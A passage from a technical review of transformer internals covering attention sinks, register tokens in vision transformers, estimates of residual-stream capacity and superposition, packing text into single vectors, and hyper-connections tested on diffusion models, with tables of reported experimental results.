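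Fewer sinks did not make the vision model better. The version with the pathway but no gate had the fewest sinks and the worst results, with 54.9% accuracy on ImageNet compared with 60.2% for the standard model. Adding the gate brought it back to 60.6%. (The two models with the pathway also started with a different scale for their attention and feed-forward outputs, so the comparison with the standard model isn't clean.)

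### Do the vision results carry over to language models?

Fesser and colleagues tested only vision models and artificial tasks. Gating reduced the number of sinks in Sun and colleagues' language models but increased it in the vision model, which is a good reason not to assume the two work alike. Part of the difference may come from how sinks are counted. The usual measure for language models is based on average attention to the first token, so it would miss a shared-update sink that moved to a different position in each text. Sun and colleagues also didn't sort their sinks by their values.

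A sink on the first token can't collect information from the rest of the text and pass it on, because in a language model that token can attend only to itself. Many models also start every text with the same marker, so the sink's value is the same each time. The remaining accounts are that a head attending to the sink makes no update or that it makes a constant one. In LLaMA3-8B the first token's values are short, and the small models stopped using an extra key whose value was long. Both results suggest that most heads write very little when they attend to the sink. But the values were measured before the output matrix, which could make a short vector longer, and an average over heads could hide a few that write a sizeable constant.

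Sinks on later tokens, such as full stops and line breaks, could carry information about the text before them. Massive activations make their normalised streams nearly identical, so little of that information can remain, but a value matrix could in principle amplify the differences that do. The swap would therefore be worth doing on these sinks in a language model. It would replace the values at a full stop that acts as a sink with those from a full stop in an unrelated text, leave the attention weights unchanged and measure the change in the predictions. If the change is no larger than the effect of using each head's average sink value, while zeroing the values makes the predictions worse, the sink supplies a constant. If neither the swap nor zeroing has any effect, attending to the full stop lets the head add almost nothing to the stream. The swap would be pointless on the first token in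 a model with a fixed starting marker, because the old and new values would be the same.

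## Testing whether register tokens hold anything

Registers take over most of the attention sinks in a vision model, but *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) introduced them as something closer to memory. The paper proposed that large vision transformers use a few patches of the image to store and process information about the whole picture, and that blank extra tokens would be a better place for it. If so, a register should contain information about the current image, and later layers should use it. There is good evidence that registers contain such information, but much weaker evidence that later layers use it.

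### High-norm patches

DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, does well on most tasks but badly at object discovery, in which a program finds objects by comparing the model's vectors for different patches. Its attention maps also had bright spots in plain background areas. Darcet and colleagues found that the output vectors at these spots were roughly ten times as long as elsewhere. In the largest DINOv2 model, most output vectors had lengths below 100, but 2.37% were above 150, or about six patches in a 256-patch image.

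These high-norm patches began to stand out around layer 15 of 40, and they appeared only after the first third of training. Of six model sizes, only the three largest had them. They tended to be patches that looked much like their neighbours, so the model could lose their content with little effect.

Size mattered less in other models. Darcet and colleagues had already found high-norm patches in base-sized versions of OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and DeiT-III, which learns from labels. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated part of the study in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) and found high-norm patches in an even smaller DeiT-III. They also found bright spots in DINOv2-L's attention maps at patches whose vectors had ordinary lengths, so an attention map isn't a reliable way to find high-norm patches.

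To see what the high-norm patches contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on the vectors of single patches from the largest DINOv2 model:

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|
| The patch's position (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| The patch's pixels (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| ImageNet class (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Type of aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |
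| Model of car (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% |

Linear probes recover less information about a patch's own part of the image from high-norm patches than from ordinary ones, and more about the whole image, although the difference on ImageNet is small. These results support saying that high-norm patches store information, in the sense that a linear probe can recover it. They don't show that the model needs to get this information from those patches, because it may be available elsewhere. A probe on the summary token did better than one on the high-norm patches on all three classification tasks in the table.

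### Adding blank tokens

Darcet and colleagues then trained models with extra tokens, called registers, whose learned starting vectors contain nothing from the image. The model discards the registers after the last layer, so they can affect the result only through the other tokens that attend to them.

With registers, the high-norm patches disappeared, and the long vectors appeared at the registers instead. Most downstream scores changed little:

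| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Overlap with the correct regions (ADE20K) | Object discovery (VOC 2007) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 35.3 → 55.4 |
| DeiT-III | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 38.8 → 37.1 |

The large gains are in object discovery, which compares patches directly. Removing a few odd vectors would help with that even if the registers held nothing useful. The remaining patches also didn't become more informative about their own part of the image. A probe predicted their position with 65.8% accuracy in a model with four registers, compared with 66.3% for ordinary patches in a model without registers.

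The information a probe could read from the high-norm patches moved to the register. In one pair of models, the probe recognised aircraft with 73.3% accuracy from a high-norm patch and 71.1% from the single register that replaced such patches. One register was enough to remove the bright spots, but ImageNet accuracy improved further with more registers. Four is now common, and *ViT-5* (2026), a vision transformer design, includes four at every model size.

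The name "register token" suggests a processor's registers, which have addresses, return exact values and lose the old value when a new one is written. A register token has a fixed place in the sequence, but an attention head that gives the token a weight of 0.7 receives 0.7 times its value vector, mixed with value vectors from other tokens whose weights total 0.3. Layers can only add to the token's residual stream, so writing a new value doesn't automatically erase the old one.

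### Registers without training

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), Jiang, Dravid and colleagues traced the high-norm patches to a small number of neurons. In OpenCLIP's base-sized model, the high norms appear after the feed-forward block of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons have consistently large activations at those patches. They found these "register neurons" automatically by averaging each early neuron's activation over the high-norm patches of many images and keeping the neurons with the highest averages, ten in OpenCLIP and 45 in DINOv2-L.

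These neurons determine where the long vectors appear. For each one, Jiang and colleagues copied its highest activation in the image to a position they chose and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The long vector and the attention then moved to the chosen position. Random neurons had no such effect, even when given the register neurons' large activations, so the direction in which a register neuron writes must matter too.

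The chosen position can also be an extra token that starts as a vector of zeros and that the model never had in training. In DINOv2-L, using such a token raised the object discovery score from 32.2 to 53.8, close to the 56.2 of a version trained with registers. Segmentation improved from 48.2 to 49.1, the same as with trained registers, and ImageNet accuracy stayed at 86.3%.

A register doesn't have to be a learned store. The new token had no trained starting vector, and starting it from random numbers or the average patch worked about as well as starting it from zeros. The learned part was in the model's other weights, specifically the neurons that mark a position and the heads that attend to it.

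Moving the long vectors also helps to show what happens to a patch's own content. CLIP models can misclassify a photo of an object with another object's name written on it. In OpenAI's original CLIP, such attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues moved the long vectors onto the patches with the writing, the success rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they covered the writing with a plain colour (7.6%). The later layers had largely stopped using the writing. This is erasure on the use reading, and stronger evidence than the low probe scores, because large values can hide content from a probe without removing it.

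### Three checks for a claimed register

A claim that a register stores something about the input should pass three checks:

1. A stated kind of reader can recover content specific to the input from the register, and does so better than from an ordinary token.
2. Swapping in the register from another input changes the output in the way that input's content would predict.
3. A constant vector, such as the register's average over many inputs, does noticeably worse than the register itself.

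Vision registers pass the first check. In DINOv2-L, a linear probe identified the ImageNet class with 83.1% accuracy from a trained register, 84.5% from Jiang and colleagues' untrained register, and 73.3% from a patch in the centre of the image. The registers' higher accuracy may not be due to the long vector, since any extra token can collect information by attending to the patches in each layer. Probing an extra token of zeros without changing the register neurons would show how much difference the long vector makes.

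Registers also contain information about colour. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, used linear probes to predict an image's average colour from DINOv2's final vectors. The average of the patch vectors explained 73.5% of the variance in colour, and adding the four registers raised this to 82.0%. They also trained a separate decoder network to rebuild the image from the registers alone. It recovered some of the colour and texture but lost most of the objects and their layout.

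For the second check, Drexlin and colleagues used a decoder that receives both the patches and the registers. They changed the colours of an image, took the registers from the changed version, and combined them with the original patches. The average colour of the rebuilt image moved towards that of the changed version. They also tried registers from entirely different scenes, and in 19 of the 20 pairs they report, the brightness moved towards that of the other scene.

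The decoder did worse with constant registers, as the third check requires. Its error in structure and texture was 0.1044 with an image's own registers and 0.1289 with their average over the training set. Drexlin and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the registers from the patches. The decoder's error was 0.1121 with predictions from the right image and 0.1333 with predictions from another image. Predictions from the wrong image were therefore worse than the average, as one would expect if the decoder relies on what the registers contain. Predictions from the right image closed about 69% of the gap between the average and the real registers, so most of what the decoder gains from the registers can be predicted from the patches.

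These results come from a decoder that Drexlin and colleagues trained afterwards, with the vision model frozen. The decoder reads the registers after the model's last layer, where none of the model's own heads can attend to them. The results show that the registers end up holding usable information about the image, but not that the vision model uses it.

Jiang and colleagues ran the third check inside a model. For each head, they averaged the extra token's key and value over 1,000 images. They then switched off the register neurons, removed the extra token, and gave every head its fixed average key and value instead. OpenCLIP's accuracy at classifying ImageNet pictures without extra training was:

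| Version of OpenCLIP | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 71.3% |
| Register neurons set to zero | 55.6% |
| Register neurons set to zero, fixed key and value added | 71.3% |

The heads clearly need some input to attend to, but for this task that input can be the same for every image. On the use reading, the register fails the check and works as a bias term.

We can't assume this holds for every register. The probe results above come from DINOv2, but the registers replaced with a constant were in OpenCLIP. Darcet and colleagues noticed that OpenCLIP's value matrices seem to filter out the high-norm patches, so those patches may already have had little to pass on. Using the constant might also remove information about colour or lighting without changing classification accuracy.

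Some evidence suggests that trained registers do a little more than supply a constant. Jiang and colleagues combined DINOv2's four trained registers into a single token by keeping the largest value in each coordinate. In the last attention layer, the update this token made to the other tokens had a cosine of 0.834 with the update from the original four. At that cosine, the part of the new update perpendicular to the original is more than half as long as the new update itself. The four registers may have different effects, although each register's effect could still be the same for every image.

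A better experiment would apply the swaps used for attention sinks to the keys and values of DINOv2's trained registers in the middle layers. If the registers store information about the image, substituting another image's values should shift the final patch vectors towards that image, and substituting each head's average should remove some information about the original image.

### Storage, computation or a place to send attention

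An extra token gives a model three things at once. Attention heads can direct surplus attention to it, its residual stream can hold information, and every feed-forward block runs once more at its position. A better score after adding tokens doesn't show which of these helped.

Gated attention offers a way to separate out the first. If registers help only because they let a head switch itself off, they should add almost nothing to a model whose heads already have gates. Fesser and colleagues included gated models in their three-seed comparison of vision transformers with and without registers. These are the average overlaps with the correct regions:

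| | ADE20K | VOC 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.166 | 0.438 |
| Registers | 0.187 | 0.499 |
| Gates for each channel | 0.186 | 0.480 |
| Both | 0.200 | 0.522 |

Registers still improved the gated model about two thirds as much as they improved the standard one. An off switch therefore seems to explain only part of the benefit. The rest could come from storage, a constant update, or moving shared updates off the patches.

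In language models, the information an extra token can collect depends on its position. Xiao and colleagues also trained a model with a learned token at the start of every text. The token worked well as a sink, but its stream is the same for every text, so it would necessarily fail all three checks.

Burtsev and colleagues (2020) added memory tokens, which predate registers, to the input of a transformer and improved its translations. An encoder that lets every token attend to every other can collect information about the sentence in these tokens, but better translations don't show that it does. The tokens' learned starting vectors also store something, but it stays the same across inputs. According to Darcet and colleagues, later work that added memory tokens while fine-tuning vision models found that the tokens didn't transfer well between tasks. This would make sense if they mostly held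 constants suited to one task.

Researchers add pause tokens and filler tokens mainly to give a model more computation. The tokens come between the question and the answer, so they can attend to the whole question. In 2023, Goyal and colleagues trained language models with pause tokens and found that the tokens helped most reliably when they were used in both pretraining and fine-tuning. In 2024, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed that small transformers could learn, with special training, to use strings of dots to solve artificial problems that they couldn't solve when they had to answer immediately.

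Filler tokens add width to the computation but not depth. In a model with 32 layers, ten filler dots add 320 runs of a feed-forward block, but the longest chain of computation to the answer still passes through 32 layers. If the model writes out intermediate steps, each new token goes back into the first layer, which lengthens the chain. Dots should therefore help with work the model can split into parallel parts, and much less with steps that depend on one another.

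Extra computation at filler tokens helps only if the answer can draw on its results, so those tokens must also hold something for a few layers. The swap can detect this, because replacing their keys and values with those from a different question should move the answer towards the one that fits that question. To test whether the tokens do more than hold copies, one could switch off the feed-forward blocks at their positions and leave attention running. If the benefit disappears, the model was probably using them for computation, though the usual caution about ablation applies.

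Tests in vision-language models are less direct. Jiang and colleagues added an untrained register to the image encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures, and removed the register before passing the patches to the language model. The average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. The language model had previously received the high-norm patches along with the others, so it apparently didn't depend on their long vectors. It may still have used information about the whole picture, which the other patches could have picked up inside the encoder.

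## Estimating how much the residual stream can carry

The claim that the residual stream is short of room began with a comparison between the number of neurons and the number of dimensions in the stream. A feed-forward block typically has four neurons for every dimension of the stream. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers therefore contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and these have to communicate through the stream with equally many neurons in later layers. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, that makes about 410,000 neurons on each side.

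The number of these neurons doesn't determine how much the stream has to carry at once. Many are inactive on any given token, and others write much the same thing. If a hundred neurons together approximate a curve, they can all write along one direction, so their result takes up one dimension. If only layer 4 reads what a neuron in layer 3 writes, the stream doesn't need to carry that output to later layers, although it may still be there.

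The ratio also doesn't depend on width, because the number of neurons per layer grows in proportion to it. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding layers contain 100 neurons per stream dimension, whether the stream has 512 dimensions or 16,384. If this ratio measured scarcity, widening a model would never reduce the scarcity, and adding layers would always increase it.

### Five things that "bandwidth" can mean

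People use "bandwidth" for several quantities that can differ by orders of magnitude within one model:

| Quantity | What it counts | In a stream of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | Numbers in the vector | 4,096 |
| Distinguishable states | Bits needed to specify one vector among all possible ones | At most 65,536 |
| Features | Properties of the text that a reader can pick out with tolerable error | Depends on the reader and on how many are active together |
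| Effective rank | Directions along which the vectors vary appreciably | Has to be measured, and depends on the formula |
| Connection width | Dimensions that one component can read or write | 1 for a neuron's output, often 128 for a head's |

*Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) defines residual-stream bandwidth as the width of the stream. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) compares the stream to a radio band in which each component has its own frequencies. This comparison is closer to a claim about features and connections.

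In communication theory, the bandwidth of a radio channel is the width of its frequency range. It limits how many independent numbers the channel can carry per second. How many bits those numbers convey also depends on the noise. With random (Gaussian) noise, Shannon's formula gives the most that one number can convey:

bits per number = ½ log₂(1 + signal power / noise power)

Measured per layer instead of per second, 4,096 numbers can convey about 13,600 bits when signal power is 100 times noise power, and 2,048 bits when the two are equal. The analogy with radio is limited because radio noise mostly comes from outside the message, whereas much of the interference when a component reads the residual stream is content that other components wrote and that some other reader may need.

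### How much active features disturb each other

We can estimate this disturbance by treating features as unit vectors in random directions. The dot product of two such vectors averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√d, or 0.044 in 512 dimensions. Suppose a component reads feature i by taking the dot product of the stream with its direction uᵢ:

reading = zᵢ + Σⱼ zⱼ (uᵢ · uⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the strength of the feature itself, and the sum runs over the other active features. Researchers call this sum interference. If k other features are active at strength 1, it has a typical size of

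√(k/d)

In 512 dimensions, 20 other features produce interference of about 0.20, and 512 other features produce about 1, which is as large as the feature itself. In 4,096 dimensions, 20 other features produce only about 0.07.

The total number of features in the model doesn't appear in this formula, but it affects the total number of reading errors. Suppose a feature is counted as present when its reading exceeds 0.5. With twenty active features in 512 dimensions, an inactive feature crosses that threshold about 0.6% of the time. A model with 10,000 features would then have nearly 60 false positives per token, about three times the number of active features. In 4,096 dimensions, the chance falls to less than one in a trillion, so even a billion features would produce almost no false positives.

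A reader can also reduce interference by reading along a direction other than the feature's own. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates this with features for "cat" and "happy". Let "cat" be (1, 0) and "happy" be (0.6, 0.8). A reader with weights (1, −0.75) responds with 1 to "cat" and 0 to "happy", although the two features overlap. However, its weight vector has length 1.25, so it amplifies other noise by a quarter. In d dimensions, a reader that still responds to its own feature can cancel interference from at most d − 1 independent directions.

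### How many features fit

A model has features in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that are nearly at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) gave examples in small artificial networks. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), these examples establish that superposition occurs in at least some situations. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. Dictionary learning, the usual method for splitting activations into features, can find interpretable features even without superposition.

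The number of features a vector can carry depends heavily on how they are decoded. Garg and colleagues asked how wide a vector must be to represent m features, at most k of them active, so that every value can be recovered. If the decoder searches for the sparsest combination of features that explains the vector, a width proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. If it uses only one dot product per feature, the required width grows roughly as k². Adding an offset and an activation function to each dot product, as in a neuron, doesn't help much.

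The square arises because Garg and colleagues require small errors for every combination of k features, including combinations where all the interference has the same sign. For twenty features in 4,096 dimensions, typical dot products of 0.016 could then add up to 0.31, instead of the usual 0.07. A language model may be able to tolerate errors on rare combinations, and would then need less width than the theorem requires.

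In both cases, though, the number of features can grow exponentially with the width. According to *The Ball and the Box* (2026), when the width d is large enough compared with the number of active features k, the number of features that fit is exponential in d/k. At a fixed width, halving k therefore roughly squares the number that fit, for example from a thousand to a million. The details of the reader matter just as much. For a neuron that detects when several features are active together, putting the threshold at the midpoint reduces the number that fit to its fourth root, such as from a hundred million to a hundred.

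Computing with features is more demanding than holding them. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) reviews constructions that carry out many logical operations in superposition over successive layers. In d dimensions, one construction handles about d^1.5 features, and another, which applies a threshold after every stage to remove accumulated errors, handles nearly d². For 4,096 dimensions, these are about 260,000 and 17 million features, ignoring logarithmic factors. Both counts are far lower than an exponential formula suggests.

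All these estimates assume that features are independent, or that the designer can choose their directions. Features in real text are correlated. If twenty active features each have a dot product of +0.05 with the one being read, because they belong to the same topic, their interference adds up to 1 instead of largely cancelling, even in a very wide stream. This might be harmless if the topic makes the feature likely anyway. Features that never occur together, such as two identities for the current token, can overlap without interfering with each other. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) studies superposition under realistic data distributions for this reason, and distinguishes features that a linear decoder can recover from those that need a non-linear one.

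### Packing a text into one vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a model can reproduce from a single input vector. They froze the model's weights, placed a separate trainable vector before each text, and adjusted that vector for up to 5,000 steps to make the model predict each token. They counted a text length as successful if the model predicted at least 99% of the tokens correctly, given the vector and the correct previous tokens.

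Llama-3.1-8B managed 1,568 tokens of a book and 792 tokens of random words. Its vectors have 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers, and a token from its vocabulary of 128,256 can convey at most 17 bits, so the nominal limit is

65,536 / 17 ≈ 3,860 tokens

The two kinds of text are much closer when measured in bits. Kuratov and colleagues calculated how many fewer bits a text requires when the model has the vector, which excludes whatever the model could have predicted by itself. The saving was about 4,870 bits for books and 4,540 for random words. This is about 7% of the nominal 65,536 bits, or a little over one bit per dimension. (As a file, the vector takes up slightly more space than the text.)

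The result depends on more than the model's width. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B both use 2,048 dimensions, but the vector saved 793 bits in the first and 2,120 in the second.

*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov et al., 2026) shows that a vector can meet the 99% criterion even when the model cannot reproduce the text on its own. The remaining errors tend to fall on the first two tokens, and a model that starts wrongly and continues from its own output never recovers. In one comparison, vectors for 1,568 tokens gave 99.96% accuracy when the model was given the correct previous tokens, but only 40% when it had to rely on its own output. Tarasov and colleagues therefore added tokens to the target one at a time and stopped when the model could no longer reproduce it perfectly. Llama-3.1-8B still reached 1,438 tokens on average.

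They also cut models down to their first few layers, retrained them briefly to repair the damage, and repeated the test. With the vector's width unchanged, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 97 tokens with one layer, 184 with two, 400 with four and 1,438 with all 32. The number of tokens recovered depends on how much computation the model reading the vector can do, as with the prompts that Słowikowski and Majewski recovered.

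The search for the vector also limits the measured capacity. In SmolLM2-1.7B, the first eight layers reproduced 455 tokens but the full model only 335, contrary to the general trend that Tarasov and colleagues report. When they restricted the search for each text to 256 dimensions, which made it more stable, the full model reproduced 957 tokens. Some of the measured capacities are therefore well below what the vector could hold.

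### How many directions the stream uses

To measure effective rank, researchers collect stream vectors from many tokens and find the directions along which they vary most. If λᵢ is the variance along direction i, one common formula is the participation ratio:

PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

Four directions with equal variance give 4. If one variance rises to 9 while the other three stay at 1, the ratio is 144/84, or about 1.7. Other definitions use the entropy of the shares pᵢ:

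effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

This gives 2.3 if the shares come from the variances 9, 1, 1 and 1, and 3.5 if they come from the square roots 3, 1, 1 and 1, as in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026). The result also depends on the choice of texts and on whether they are analysed together. That paper analyses the tokens of each prompt separately and then averages the spectra. If every text used ten directions, but a different ten from the other texts, this method would give about ten, while a calculation on all the texts together could give hundreds.

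The published values are small relative to model width. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained 12-layer models with 768 dimensions and found participation ratios of about 10 in the middle layers and 70 or more at the last layer. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated that the intrinsic dimension of the states in six models peaked at about 19 to 22, whether the width was 768 or 2,048. *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025) applied a similar idea to the Pythia models' embeddings and called 90–98% of their dimensions redundant.

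A low intrinsic dimension doesn't necessarily make the remaining dimensions redundant. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a position on a surface, however much the surface bends. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but doesn't fit on a line, and a curve that winds through all 4,096 dimensions also has an intrinsic dimension of 1. A component that reads the stream linearly may therefore need many more dimensions than the intrinsic dimension.

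A low effective rank doesn't establish that the other directions are free either. As with the compression valley, a few large values can lower the effective rank without removing any content, and *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that massive activations necessarily lower it. So a fall in effective rank need not involve deletion. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) found that, in a layer at the narrowest point of two models, attention raised the effective rank by about 5% while the feed-forward block lowered it by about 7%. The feed-forward block could do this by strengthening an already prominent direction.

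Oskin's interventions are better evidence about whether models need a particular effective rank. Training every layer to be directly readable by the unembedding reduced the participation ratio in the earlier part of the network from about 25 to 14, while perplexity and two language benchmarks stayed within the normal range. Inserting a fixed rotation partway through the network roughly doubled the ratio, and seven of eight training runs reached normal quality. At least in these small models, the number of directions in use can change by a factor of three or more with little effect on performance, so that number is a poor measure of how much capacity a model needs.

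Some researchers instead measure the effective rank of the model's sensitivity to small changes in the stream. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) calculated how small changes at the start of the stream affect its end. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank of this map was 6.7, compared with about 436 for a single layer, and the paper concludes that only about seven of 4,096 input directions survive. Seven sixteen-bit numbers hold only 112 bits, but Kuratov and colleagues got the same model to reproduce text containing more than 4,800 bits of information from one input vector. The comparison isn't exact, because their vector acts on later positions through attention, over hundreds of steps. Even so, effective rank largely ignores directions that the model amplifies less than others, and those directions can still carry content.

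### Narrow channels between heads

Each head in GPT-2 small reads and writes through 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, and two heads may communicate through far fewer. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) looked for such channels among heads whose roles earlier studies had identified. For a prompt like "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", heads known as inhibition heads steer a later head away from "John", so that it copies "Mary".

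To measure the connection between two components, Merullo and colleagues used the composition score from the 2021 paper:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

Here W is the matrix the earlier component writes through, R is the matrix the later component reads through, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The scores for whole heads were too noisy to be useful, so Merullo and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. In most of the inhibition heads, one or two parts scored much higher than the rest. Removing the highest-scoring part of a single head generally weakened the steering by 7–14%. Setting a head's output to different points along one such direction determined whether the later head avoided the first or the second name, whatever the names were.

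They found one-dimensional channels into queries and two-dimensional channels into values, but no similar channels into keys. Later work studies even smaller units. *Beyond Components* (2025) finds that separate directions within one head can have different functions, and *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces which of these directions matter for a given prompt.

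A narrow channel can run out of room as it carries more items. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a list of objects, then a shuffled list with one object missing, and tested whether it could name the missing one. They set the heads' outputs to many points in the three-dimensional space spanned by three of the inhibition directions. Different regions of this space made the later head attend to different positions in the list. The regions shrank as the list grew, and began to break up at about nine or ten objects.

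This is some of the most direct evidence that a model runs short of room, but the shortage is in a three-dimensional channel, not in the 768-dimensional residual stream. Lack of room also doesn't explain all the errors. When Merullo and colleagues used the right answer to choose the point in the three-dimensional space, accuracy rose from 64% to 86% on three objects, and to about 51% on eight, roughly what the unmodified model achieved on four. The channel still had only three dimensions, so some of the errors came from the model writing the wrong point.

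Wang extended the composition score to every pair of components in seven models. If the directions were random, C² would average 1/d. Between 70% and 89% of head pairs were far from this value, with some strongly connected and others overlapping less than chance would predict. The random-vector estimate of interference is therefore too high for some pairs of heads and too low for others. Wang used only the weights, so the scores show which connections are possible but don't measure how much passes through them on real text.

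Wang also combined these scores to find a two-dimensional part of the stream in six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Removing this part reduced the models' ability to repeat earlier sequences by 82–96%. It was different from the directions of greatest variance, so an effective rank would give it little weight.

### Why a trained model uses less than a vector can hold

A search can run for thousands of steps on one text and find a vector that suits only that text. A block in a trained model has to write its output in a single pass, using the same weights for every text. The later components that read this output also have fixed weights, so the same content has to appear in a similar form each time.

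When Kuratov and colleagues optimised vectors to encode the same text from different starting points, the vectors were often no more alike than vectors for different texts. Even when two vectors each reproduced the text perfectly, mixtures of them gave errors. A neuron couldn't learn to detect a topic in such vectors by reading one direction, even though the whole text, including its topic, can be recovered from each of them.

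Optimised vectors can also disrupt the rest of the computation. Tarasov and colleagues placed an optimised vector in front of the text it encoded and gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions about how passages continue. Accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, although the original text was still there. On a test that required the model to write its answer, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector did little harm. Blocking attention to the optimised vector in the first several layers restored accuracy on the multiple-choice questions but destroyed the model's ability to reproduce the text. These results show that a vector can hold a text in a form that interferes with ordinary reading, but they don't test whether the model could answer from the vector alone.

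Ordinary layers therefore could not simply start using the unused 93% of the nominal bits. A low effective rank also doesn't show that dimensions are scarce, since a model may use few directions because it needs no more. To find out whether extra dimensions would help, researchers have to change the width and retrain the model.

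## Widening or narrowing the residual stream to see whether room is scarce

If the residual stream is short of room, adding room should improve a model's predictions even when the model does no extra computation. It should help most on tasks that make the stream carry a lot at once. Increasing the width d is a poor test because every head and neuron reads and writes vectors of length d, so a wider stream also adds weights and computation. If the feed-forward layers have four neurons per dimension, doubling d quadruples their weights. An improvement could come from these additions rather than the extra room.

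Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, largely avoid this problem. They give the model several parallel residual streams, but each block still computes at the original width.

### Reading, mixing and writing

At each token position, a model with hyper-connections keeps n streams of width d, usually four. All of them start as copies of the token's embedding. Three small maps then connect the streams to each block:

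1. The read map adds the streams together with a weight for each, which gives the block one vector of width d as its input.
2. The mixing map replaces each stream with a weighted combination of all the streams.
3. The write map adds the block's output to each stream, again with a weight for each.

With read weights aᵢ, mixing weights Mᵢⱼ and write weights bᵢ, the update is

y = F(Norm(Σᵢ aᵢ xᵢ))

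new xᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ xⱼ + bᵢ y

Suppose two streams hold 4 and 1 in some coordinate. With read weights of 0.5 and 1, the block reads 3. If each stream keeps 0.9 of its own value and takes 0.1 of the other's, mixing changes the values to 3.7 and 1.3. If the block outputs 2 and the write weights are 1 and 0, the streams end up with 5.7 and 1.3. Training fixes all these weights in static versions, while in dynamic versions the model computes them from the streams for each token.

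Mixing can make a deep model unstable, because its effects multiply from block to block. If every mixing map enlarged the streams by 10%, they would be about 300 times larger after 60 blocks. *xHC* (2026) explains that manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) prevent this by making each mixing map doubly stochastic, meaning that its weights can't be negative and every row and column sums to one. Mixing then only averages the streams and leaves their total unchanged, as in the example, where 4 + 1 and 3.7 + 1.3 are both 5.

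However, repeated mixing under this constraint can make the streams more alike and so reduce the room that the extra streams were meant to provide. In the example, one mixing step shrinks the difference between the two streams from 3 to 2.4. After 20 such steps, only about 1% of the original difference would remain, unless blocks kept writing different amounts to the two streams.

### A task that overloads the stream

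The clearest test of scarcity comes from diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. During training, the network receives a mixture of a clean image x and random noise ε:

xₜ = t·x + (1 − t)·ε

The time t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean image). The network can learn to predict either the clean image or the velocity, v = x − ε, which is the direction in which the mixture changes as t increases. We can convert either prediction into the other because v = (x − xₜ)/(1 − t).

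If a pixel has a clean value of 0.5 and noise of −1.2, then at t = 0.25 the network receives −0.775, and the velocity is 1.7. A network that predicts the clean image only has to output 0.5, because the formula that converts this prediction to a velocity takes the noisy value straight from the input. A network that predicts the velocity has to output 1.7, so its residual stream must carry the noisy value through every block. Liang, Kou and colleagues, in *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers*, call this requirement to preserve input information for the output "residual-stream burden".

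The transformer treats each patch of 16 × 16 pixels as a token, which gives 768 colour values per token. Eight directions account for 90% of the variance in clean patches. Reaching the same share for the velocity takes 668 directions, because the velocity includes noise, which varies equally in all 768.

Liang and colleagues then compared one stream with four, using mHC and keeping the parameters and computation nearly the same. They scored the generated images by FID, which measures how far their statistics are from those of real images, so lower is better. They also tested a model that generates DINOv2 image features instead of pixels.

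| What the model predicts | FID with one stream | FID with four streams |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pixels | 10.19 | 9.78 |
| Velocity of pixels | 139.83 | 25.36 |
| Clean DINOv2 features | 5.50 | 3.93 |
| Velocity of DINOv2 features | 16.56 | 3.98 |

For pixels, the extra streams cut the error by 82% when the model had to carry the noise and by only 4% when it didn't. This is what we would expect if the single stream was overloaded in the first case but not in the second. The DINOv2 results show the same pattern, although the clean prediction also improved by 29%, so extra streams must help with something besides carrying noise.

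In another experiment, Liang and colleagues increased the load without changing what the model predicts, by rescaling the clean patches so that they varied equally in every direction. The rescaling can be undone exactly, but it raised the FID for clean prediction from 10.19 to 132.95. If overload caused this increase, extra streams should help this model too.

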